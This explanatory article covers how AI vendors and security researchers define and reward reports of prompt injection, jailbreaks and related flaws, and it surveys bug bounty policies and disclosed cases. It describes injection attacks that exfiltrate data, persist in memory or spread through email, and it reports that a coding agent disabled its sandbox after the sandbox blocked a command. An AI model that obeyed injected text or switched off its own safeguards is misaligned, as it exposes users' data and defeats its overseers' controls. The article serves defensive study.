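# How Vendors and Security Researchers Define Harm in Generative AI Systems

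## How AI assistants are attacked and how flaws are reported

Generative AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the companies that build or sell these assistants (vendors) publish disclosure policies, rules on how outsiders can report flaws and which reports count. Some also pay for good reports through a bug bounty. The reports come from security researchers, people and firms outside the vendor who look for flaws. Vendors and researchers often agree on what an assistant did but disagree about whether it was a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone break a security property of the system), some other kind of safety problem, or intended behavior. Repair, payment and public notice usually depend on that classification.

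### One stream of text

A firm that runs an assistant for scoring job applications (the operator) writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before all other text. In this example, the instructions are to score each CV against the advertised role and to keep the salary bands confidential. A recruiter, the user, types a request to rank this week's applicants, and the software then adds the CVs. If the assistant has tools, the model can also issue a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out, such as booking an interview in the recruiter's calendar. The result comes back as more text. An assistant that carries out several such steps without asking a person at each one is an agent.

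A model receives material from parties with very different authority as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Developers mark the sequence with role labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model treats text from tools as information, never as commands. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but create no hard security boundary.

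Ye and colleagues measured how weak the labels are. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. The model was identifying the role from the style of the text instead of the labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion of this kind to 70% where it found the most.

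One chat about gardening is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues report similar results on other models, and earlier work suggests the same. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor retraining the models separated the two reliably without making the models less useful.

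### Injections, jailbreaks and hallucinations

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. In a direct injection, the user types the text, as when the recruiter writes a message that overrides the system prompt and reveals the salary bands. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, email or web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, as when the recruiter gets the assistant to write a threatening letter. A hallucination is fluent but false output that occurs without an attacker, such as a summary that credits a candidate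 with a degree that isn't in the CV.

Official definitions are less tidy than this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct attack, aimed at the restrictions on a model's output. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (March 2026 version) describes prompt injection as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to data or behaviour, and jailbreaking as a more comprehensive attempt to get past a model's ethical constraints. Among vendors, OpenAI defines prompt injection partly by who the attacker is. In its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI, so the recruiter who extracts the salary bands has not injected anything.

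Sources also disagree about what sort of flaw this is. NIST likens it to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed. Parameterised queries set in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database engine can never run the rest. A language model has no equivalent place for a fix, because it only predicts the next token. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider with fewer privileges can get to use its own privileges on their behalf.

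Even perfect labels would not settle every case, because the same text can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) is by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, several of whom work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports to Microsoft. It gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is just part of the content. If the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. Similarly, an email asking for details of a stock market listing may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. Neither a filter nor a triage team can distinguish these cases using only the suspicious text.

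### What security means, and against whom

Security engineers traditionally sort damage by three properties. Confidentiality means only entitled people can read the data, and the assistant would break it by showing one applicant's CV to another applicant. Integrity means nobody changes data or behaviour without authority, so the candidate with the hidden text has broken it. Availability means the system works when its legitimate users need it, and a document that makes the assistant return blank answers would break it.

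NIST uses the same three headings for generative AI, with privacy in place of confidentiality. It adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means deliberately circumventing restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. NIST added this goal to cover jailbreaks. The recruiter with the threatening letter, for example, has not read anyone else's data, corrupted anyone else's results or locked anyone out. Vendors and researchers disagree about whether such an act is a security matter at all. The invented degree makes the ranking wrong, but it fits none of NIST's four headings, because all four describe what an attacker wants.

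A threat model states who might attack, what they can control and what they want. NIST distinguishes between attackers who can only send queries, those who control documents or web pages that the model will read, and those who can tamper with the training data or the model itself. A threat model also depends on the product. Chang and colleagues point out that an email assistant with long-term memory faces quite different injections from a tool that summarises one document and forgets it. Their hardest cases include an insider whose emails the system treats as trusted. If a vendor's threat model omits that insider, the vendor can call the resulting leak out of scope even though a researcher who includes the insider will call it a security flaw.

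A threat model leads to security boundaries, the lines a vendor promises to enforce, such as the one between two users' data. Web browsers have well-established boundaries, and Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) lists three: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser writes the address bar. The boundaries for assistants are newer and less settled. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of indirect injection with demonstrations on Microsoft's Bing Chat, argued that an attacker could cross crucial boundaries remotely, just by placing text where an assistant would retrieve it. Such an attack can do more harm when the assistant has tools. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports on Ariel Fogel,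 a contributor to the software security project OWASP, who warned that a successful injection can now trigger a chain of real actions where it once produced a bad answer.

The terms weakness, vulnerability, exploit and incident also have distinct meanings, as a case from autumn 2026 shows. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, the research group Cato AI Labs found three ways to make Copilot leak data after it read a malicious email. The weakness was a general property of the design, which allowed text from an attacker to become an instruction. The vulnerabilities were the three specific routes by which data could then leave Microsoft's systems, and the exploits were Cato's working demonstrations. An incident would have been an event in which somebody came to harm, and the researchers found no evidence of one. Microsoft closed all three routes between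 mid-September and mid-November, but Cato observed that the weakness remained.

### From discovery to verdict

Several coding assistants contain a small built-in browser so that the AI can preview a developer's project. The research firm Forever Security tested five of these products and found that each failed to enforce one of the three browser rules, according to a report that Help Net Security covered in October 2026. In Anthropic's Claude Desktop, Microsoft's VS Code and OpenAI's Codex, a single local file could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked a link to that file. The test, run on Forever's own machine, collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. This is exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not entitled to it.

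Forever reported the problem to Anthropic on July 23 and to OpenAI on July 27. During triage, when a vendor decides whether a report is valid and how severe it is, Anthropic and Microsoft both declined the report. They cited Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks the developer whether to trust a project folder. According to Help Net Security's account, neither disputed that the file could read the disk. Both vendors treat the prompt as the boundary, and a developer who clicks "Trust" has let the project through it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the assistants are unusable without that click, so everyone makes it and the prompt protects nobody.

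Anthropic accepted as valid a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. If both reports described the same flaw, Anthropic's decision depended on something other than the code. OpenAI had not answered by late October. Cursor's product had a separate flaw that let a web page cause commands to run on the developer's machine. Cursor patched it three weeks after Forever's report but never replied.

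Definitions can exclude a report before anyone assesses its merits. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's supplementary "bug bar" for machine learning, which staff use to sort reports. The research behind it covered both malicious and accidental failures, but the bug bar includes only the malicious ones, where the behaviour would lead to a security incident or the deployment of a fix. A hallucination therefore receives no severity rating, however expensive it is.

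Even when a vendor accepts a report, others may disagree with its severity rating. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* describes a flaw that Varonis found and rated critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the attack required user interaction. The US National Vulnerability Database listed it as requiring no interaction, with a score of 7.5, or high.

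OpenAI's bug bounty pays for injection techniques when the researcher shows a realistic attack path that could unintentionally expose user data. A recognised vulnerability may eventually get a CVE, a public identifier that lets customers look it up, but this can take months. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Varonis privately reported a Copilot flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft published the patch and the CVE together on August 18, 2026.

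### The questions that divide the parties

Who is harmed depends on the type of attack. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the assistant's own user, who has only asked for help. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any victim may be someone who has never used the product.

The kind of harm that counts is just as contentious. OpenAI's guide gives two examples of prompt injection. In one, text planted in an apartment listing gets the assistant to recommend the wrong apartment. In the other, an email gets it to send away the user's bank statements. OpenAI's bounty, as the guide describes it, fits the second attack but seems to exclude the first.

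It can also be hard to say whose action caused the damage. In the Cursor case, the attacker wrote the page, and the developer approved the command by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox, an enclosure that limits what code can reach, then blocked the command. According to Help Net Security, the agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. A vendor that considers only the events up to the developer's approval will reach a different conclusion from a researcher who also considers what the agent did next.

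It is unclear whether anyone can fix the weakness that prompt injection exploits. David C doubts that it will ever go away as SQL injection did, and advises designers to limit what a manipulated model can reach. OpenAI compares the problem to online scams and expects to work on it for years. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise directs much of the defensive effort at limiting the damage from successful attacks. Some researchers still hope to fix the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes representing data and instructions differently from the point where text enters the model, and reports better separation between the two even without dedicated safety training. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves open whether full separation is attainable, and adds that hostile data could still corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools, even if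 the agent followed no outside instruction.

In practice the attacks have become harder. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes on AI security, describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, plain commands hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, while a disguised version of the same commands worked 56% to 70% of the time. These results suggest that crude attacks now mostly fail, but that their failure is poor evidence about careful ones. Willison draws much the same lesson and still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. A triage team therefore has to rule on a weakness that no patch removes but that recurs in vulnerabilities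 a patch can close.

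## The vendors' test: a security boundary must be crossed

The large vendors judge an attack by what it achieves rather than how it works. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta word their rules differently, but the strongest version of their shared position is that a report counts as a vulnerability when an attacker can harm someone else by breaking a protection the vendor has promised. For example, if text hidden in a CV makes an AI hiring assistant email every other applicant's CV to the candidate, the vendor has a vulnerability to fix, because private data has reached someone with no right to it. A recruiter who coaxes the same assistant into writing a threatening letter has broken no such protection. The vendor may still want that report, but it will send it to a different team and usually won't pay for it.

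The vendors' test treats an AI product like any other software. In late December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, found that Meta AI assigned an identifying number to prompts and responses, and that changing the number made Meta's servers return a stranger's conversation. Meta deployed a fix on January 24, 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*. The bug did not involve the language model's behavior. Another researcher, Aonan Guan, did exploit model behavior, using prompt injection to make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal access keys and other secrets. All three companies paid bounties, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports. If only the outcome matters, both kinds of report should go through the same process.

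A triage team can also determine whether a boundary was crossed by checking facts, such as whether one customer's email reached another customer. By contrast, people may argue indefinitely about how a model should have responded to an odd request. Knowing how the boundary was crossed often suggests a fix as well, as when Microsoft closed the three routes out of Copilot that Cato had found.

The test's weak point is that each vendor decides which protections it promises and can revise the list without changing any code.

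### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft's bug bar for machine learning dated from 2019, before chat assistants reached the public. In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added three categories to the company's general severity scale. Inference manipulation meant changing a model's response to a single request without changing the model. Model manipulation meant tampering with the data or the model during training. Inferential information disclosure meant working out confidential information from a model's answers, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

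The 2023 announcement used the term "command injection" instead of "prompt injection", because Microsoft did not regard getting text into a prompt as a vulnerability in itself. Microsoft counted an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task, but not irrelevant text. Severity depended on how the product used the manipulated response. A report was out of scope if only the attacker saw the response, and severity rose if other users saw it or if it fed into a decision about them. Microsoft said the excluded cases still mattered and asked researchers to send them to the product's feedback channel, "similarly to other non-security bugs".

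The current edition of Microsoft's classification returns to the ordinary term, prompt injection, and defines it more narrowly as injecting instructions that produce unintended output with "a specific security impact". Microsoft rates an attack Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click at least once. If the hiring assistant were a Microsoft service, a CV that stole the other applicants' files while the assistant worked through the queue unattended would be Critical. The same theft would be Important if the recruiter had to click on a link first. The table also lists a lesser impact, the ability to influence the generated output, which is what the candidate achieves by getting the assistant to recommend an interview.

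Microsoft applies the same scale to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong. Under the 2023 announcement, researchers had to show a clear alteration that consistently caused the error and had a security impact; finding a wrong answer was not enough.

For inferential disclosure, severity depends on how sensitive the data is. Copying a model with confidential weights is rated Critical. Reconstructing confidential training records or extracting another user's confidential input is Important, and confirming that a known confidential record was in the training set is Moderate. All of these are rated Low when the data is public. The attacker must also be sufficiently confident in the inference, so a lucky guess about someone's medical history would not qualify.

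Microsoft has also narrowed the scheme in two places. In 2023 it listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability and rated it by how sensitive the prompt was. It now states that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability. The recruiter who got the assistant to reveal the salary bands would have found a vulnerability under the earlier edition but not under the current one, although the assistant's behaviour is identical. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what Microsoft promises to protect. The change makes sense from an engineering standpoint, because a system prompt sits in the same stream of text as everything else and is a poor place for secrets.

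The model manipulation category no longer exists, though some of what it covered may still count under the general scale. For example, the 2023 announcement described directly altering a model's stored weights as ordinary tampering.

The current edition lists harmful output in a separate table, with eleven categories that range from weapons information to unfair treatment of particular groups. Microsoft decides whether a report of this kind is in scope for investigation but gives it no severity rating. The security ratings measure access to data and accounts, including whose data leaked and how many clicks it took, and have no obvious place for output such as a racial slur. Microsoft instead assesses harmful output against its Responsible AI Principles and considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the product.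 It describes the arrangement as provisional and invites reports that might help it develop the standard.

### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, offers between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. A flaw must be rated at least Moderate on either the AI or the online services severity classification, and must be reproducible on the latest version of the product.

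The awards suggest how Microsoft ranks AI flaws against older ones. A complete report of a critical code injection, in which an attacker runs their own code on the service, earns $30,000. Critical information disclosure earns $12,000. Critical inference manipulation, the category that contains prompt injection, earns $8,000, the same as cross-site scripting, an older type of flaw in web pages. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a prompt injection that leaks data might earn $12,000 instead. Incomplete reports earn a tenth as much.

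The exclusions follow the classification closely. Microsoft will not normally pay for:

- prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker
- attempts to leak the system prompt
- hallucinations in which the model pretends to run code
- content issues, which researchers can submit through the same portal under the heading "AI derived harm"

A more general exclusion, which could exclude more than any of these, covers patterns or categories of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection as a whole could plausibly fit that description, and Microsoft reserves the right to decide. It promises to review each submission individually, and a report that falls outside the Copilot bounty may still earn money under its standard award policy.

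### Google's path from abuse to AI vulnerabilities

Google started from a broader category than security vulnerabilities, which it calls abuse risks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. One example is a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews that Google's systems miss. The review feature works, and nobody has broken into anything. According to the rules, a security vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature and needs protection against exploitation at scale.

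In October 2023 Google extended this programme to generative AI. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023) explained that the criteria drew on exercises by Google's AI red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to test them. Under the heading of abuse, Google would accept a prompt injection that the victim could not see and that changed the state of the victim's account, or an injection into a tool whose response was used in decisions directly affecting victims. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in the researcher's own session, along with anything harmful that people could already do with other tools.

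Rewards ran from $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely the attack was and how much damage it could do. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change. Google also found that many researchers were working on jailbreaks regardless of the rules and wanted the programme to cover them. It made no promises, but planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks and ways of classifying them.

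Jailbreaks remained excluded when Google next changed the programme's rules. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program that October, with a single reward table for abuse and security. By then the company had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports. Two of its engineering managers conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the old arrangement (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

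The new programme has eight categories and pays most for flaws in flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini apps. In the table below, the two highest rewards come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the lowest figure comes from NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs*. The $5,000 caps come from the news aggregator Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* and are less certain.

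| Category | What the attacker does | Top reward for a flagship product |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting code on a Google-branded page that other users see without a warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
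| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets at data that access controls should have blocked | Lower |
| Unauthorised product usage | Switches on server features without authorisation | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product working for someone else | Lower, sometimes only $500 |

Reports of rogue actions in standard products, such as the developer tool AI Studio, earn up to $15,000. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Particle.news.

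Google's AI bounty program covers some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek, in covering the launch, reported that they were out of scope, together with jailbreaks and alignment issues. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two that Google gives as examples of qualifying bugs. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The other summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google must therefore exclude only injections that lead to nothing on its list of qualifying bugs, such as a user's own prompt that makes Gemini swear.

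Google's explanation for leaving harmful content out of its bounty has shifted somewhat. In 2024 Google stressed the difficulty of running a bounty for jailbreaks. In 2025 Kotsovinos and Flynn stressed that a product's feedback button records the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose problems and retrain the model over the long term.

In another late-2026 update, *Expanding Transparency*, Google said it would automatically publish reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaw. On the scale above, only rogue actions and sensitive data exfiltration earn that much. Outsiders will be able to study what Google accepts at the top of its scale, but the policy does not cover rejected reports, which would show more about where the boundary lies.

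### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI has excluded model behaviour from its security bounty since the programme began in April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program*, 2023). The bounty paid up to $20,000 at launch. Its rules, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, exclude issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have an additional, verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI prints this exclusion between two identical warnings, in capital letters, not to skim it. Running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox is also out of scope because it is an intended feature, but escaping the sandbox is in scope.

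In March 2026 OpenAI added a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Accepted issues include third-party text that, at least half the time, hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular kinds of harmful output.

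Companies can therefore classify the same attack differently. Microsoft would treat an injection that steals a user's data as a security vulnerability and rate it Critical or Important. OpenAI lists it under safety, though its staff may move reports between its safety and security programmes. The two companies differ less in practice than in their labels, because both require a victim and pay for reports.

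Anthropic's rules are closer to those for conventional software. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws such as misconfigured servers and SQL injection, and excludes adversarial testing of models and content issues. In May 2026 the company moved vulnerability reports to a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, for which Anthropic provides a separate email address. The terms do not name prompt injection, but the payment to Guan suggests that Anthropic will accept reports of prompt injection that exposes secrets.

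The Anthropic terms also cover the coding agent Claude Code, which has a mode that lets it change every file in the current folder without asking. Other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched on the mode responsible and does not consider the result a vulnerability. This resembles the reasoning about Workspace Trust, where a developer's click moved the boundary. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways to bypass the agent's request for permission to run a command, but it warns that it is already working on a general fix and will probably close such reports as duplicates.

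Meta gives the least detail. On its scope page, it lists the meta.ai website as eligible and asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, giving the extraction of training data as the example. The page mentions neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection, so they are covered only by a general rule that many software bugs are not security issues because they create no security or privacy risk.

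In these programmes, the party harmed can be the vendor itself. Microsoft rates model theft as Critical if the weights are confidential, Google pays for reports of it, and OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning. None of these has to harm a customer, so the vendors' test is better described as protecting whatever the vendor has undertaken to guard, including its own property, than as protecting users.

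### The reasons for leaving reports out

Vendors justify the exclusions with several arguments, and some are much better than others.

One reason vendors reject a report is that the product did what its makers expected. ChatGPT's code interpreter exists to run Python, so a researcher who gets it to run Python in its sandbox has only used it as intended. A model that pretends to be a computer and invents the results has only produced made-up text. Few people would dispute these cases, but it is harder to say what counts as expected when a researcher extracts a system prompt. In 2023, Microsoft rated this by the sensitivity of the prompt, but it now dismisses it. Google's Abuse rules counted it only when the prompt held sensitive information. The answer depends on the vendor's policy, so a researcher can't find it by testing the product.

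Google also argued that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. This is reasonable as a security rule, since a person who extracts rude text for their own amusement gets around the vendor's restrictions without touching anyone else's data. But the argument holds only if the output stays in the session. If the recruiter sends the threatening letter to an applicant, the applicant becomes a victim, though through the recruiter's own action. NIST covers such cases under misuse enablement, but the vendors' security rules mostly don't.

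OpenAI's main argument is that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can correct a faulty permission check in an afternoon, but making a model refuse a whole class of requests takes research and retraining, and may alter its other behaviour. This is a good reason to send the report to the people who train the model, but the difficulty of fixing a behaviour doesn't determine how much damage it can do. Google's Abuse programme, by contrast, paid for reports of problems that were inherent to a feature and that Google could only mitigate. If David C is right, prompt injection has no direct fix either, yet all these vendors except perhaps Meta clearly accept some reports of it. OpenAI has since become more flexible. A flaw outside the listed categories of its safety programme may qualify if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable,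 discrete remediation steps".

The number of possible jailbreaks is a more serious problem. Google suggested that any given model may have infinitely many, and that blocking them all may be infeasible. A bounty program normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one. If one researcher gets forbidden text by asking for a poem and another gets it by asking for a play, it isn't clear whether they have found one flaw or two. A vendor that paid for every variant could spend without limit and make its model hardly any safer.

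Taken alone, though, this argument would also rule out prompt injection, since an attacker can reword an injection just as freely. The vendors avoid this problem by counting injections by their effects. Endless phrasings may get an assistant to send data out, but the data can leave by far fewer routes, and closing a route blocks it for every phrasing. This seems to be the best defence of the boundary test, but it applies only where such a route exists. It doesn't cover a threatening letter on the recruiter's own screen, because the letter has not left by any route that an engineer could close.

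Grouping reports by cause can also go too far. Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities that share one underlying issue, which is normal practice and sensible for ordinary code. But if the underlying issue is that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a triage team that groups reports by that weakness, rather than by the route each attack takes, could dismiss every new prompt injection as a duplicate of the first.

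### An attack that works once in a hundred tries

The remaining argument is that AI flaws are hard to reproduce. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, even with an identical configuration. Google said that when a reported attack fails, its staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

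A little arithmetic shows what a success rate of 1% means for the attacker. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. With 500 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the average number of successes is five. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. But a member of the triage team who tries the attack ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing every try fail, and may reasonably close the report.

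A fixed threshold makes this worse. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that requiring an exploit to work at least half the time would exclude most real findings about a probabilistic system, such as an injection that works 8% of the time. OpenAI's safety programme has such a rule. By the formula above, an attacker whose injection works half the time needs seven tries for a 99% chance of success, and one whose injection works 8% of the time needs 56. Only the first injection could qualify for payment, although the second attacker would need to send only about fifty more emails.

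The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they may not be. Google noted that closely related models respond differently and that an issue can vanish and return as the tuning changes. If an attack always works on one configuration in a hundred and never on the rest, 500 tries against a single assistant would have only a 1% chance of succeeding, but one try against each of 500 customers with unrelated configurations would almost certainly succeed at least once. A vendor may also notice repeated attempts and block them, making later tries less likely to succeed. The formula therefore fits a bulk mailing better than a long campaign against one account.

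Some attacks work less than 1% of the time. In the public challenge that Willison described, all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email failed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, that result would be practically impossible, so the true rate for those attempts must have been far lower. A vendor can fairly say that some attacks are too unreliable to worry about, but only if it knows their success rate, which it can't learn from one failed reproduction.

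If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a triage team must run it 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A script can do this easily when each try is a single prompt, but it takes much more work when each try involves setting up a mailbox, planting a message and waiting for an agent to act on it. The researcher could do part of that work by supplying logs and counts of successes and failures. Microsoft already asks for the conversation ID, and Google has considered how to collect the technical details it would need without compromising users' privacy. Poor reproducibility therefore justifies demanding better evidence from researchers, but not concluding that an attack is harmless.

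### The flood of reports

Vendors reply that someone has to check all this evidence, and their staff are already overwhelmed. In late 2026 Google was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report had become three times as long, because researchers were using AI agents to find flaws and write them up. That October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration of every flaw. Meta tells researchers to expect delays because it receives so many reports that it has to handle the riskiest ones first.

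Repeated testing would add to the staff's workload. If each of the roughly 140 reports in Google's first year had needed 299 tries, the staff would have had to run about 42,000. They would also have had to judge each result, and for harmful text that often means a person reading it. Requiring a demonstrated victim keeps the queue short with little effort from staff, because it shifts the work to the researcher, and a machine-written report that describes no real attack will usually not meet the requirement.

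These figures cover bug reports in general, though, and the frozen programme dealt with open-source software, so they do not show that reports about AI behaviour are unusually bad. In Google's first year of taking generative AI reports, the share that led to a change was similar to the share across its wider programme. Jailbreaks were officially out of scope that year, and nobody knows how paying for them would have affected the rate.

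A shortage of staff can justify handling the most dangerous reports first, as Meta does, or declining to pay for some kinds of report. It is a weaker reason for deciding that a behaviour is not a vulnerability, because staffing does not change how dangerous the behaviour is.

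## The researchers' case that obeying an attacker is a flaw

Many security researchers think the vendors' test comes too late. By the time anyone can show a victim and a crossed boundary, an attacker's text has already taken control of the assistant, and these researchers regard that loss of control as the flaw. The damage depends on what the assistant is connected to. If a hiring assistant can only score CVs, hidden text in a CV produces a bad score. If the employer later adds an email tool, the same trick can send applicants' files to a stranger, although nobody has changed the model. On this broad view, the product was already vulnerable before the employer added the tool.

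The argument is strongest for companies that sell models to other developers. These companies can't know which tools their customers will attach, but they can test whether outside text redirects the model. If they wait for evidence that someone has been harmed, they will learn about the problem from the first customer to connect a dangerous tool.

### From Bing Chat to agents

The 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for* was an early and influential statement of the broad view. In it, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and their colleagues argued that once an assistant retrieves outside text, processing that text is much like running arbitrary code. Security engineers treat an attacker's ability to run code on someone else's machine as a serious vulnerability, regardless of what the attacker does with it or what the machine holds, and Microsoft pays its highest Copilot award for it. If an injected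 instruction is equivalent to code, the same reasoning should apply.

To show the range of possible damage, the team built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, handling email and storing notes. One malicious email made the assistant forward the injection to contacts in the user's address book. Another injection left part of itself in the assistant's notes and took control again in a later session, after the team had reset the assistant. On Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could do much less, injected text made the assistant deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and leave the New York Times out of its answers. The same weakness had different consequences depending on the assistant's tools.

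Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, and their attacks on a code completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs. They also called it a "grey area" whether they had found a completely new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts could steer a model.

Three years later Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, still described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem. According to Poireault, he also said that safeguards designed for human operators can fail when the operator is an agent. In some attacks a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent needed only commands that were already on the list. A test that looks for a broken protection may miss such an attack, since the agent had permission for everything it did.

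Data from the security firm Ox Security suggest that some attackers now find it enough to persuade an agent to misuse the permissions it already has. Ox analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the suspicious MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents, 22% contained prompt injection or a related trick called tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that ran on installation or import. Among the suspicious agent skills, which give agents reusable instructions, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none contained code that ran on installation or import. Ox sells security products, and its percentages cover only components it had already flagged, so they don't measure how common such attacks are overall.

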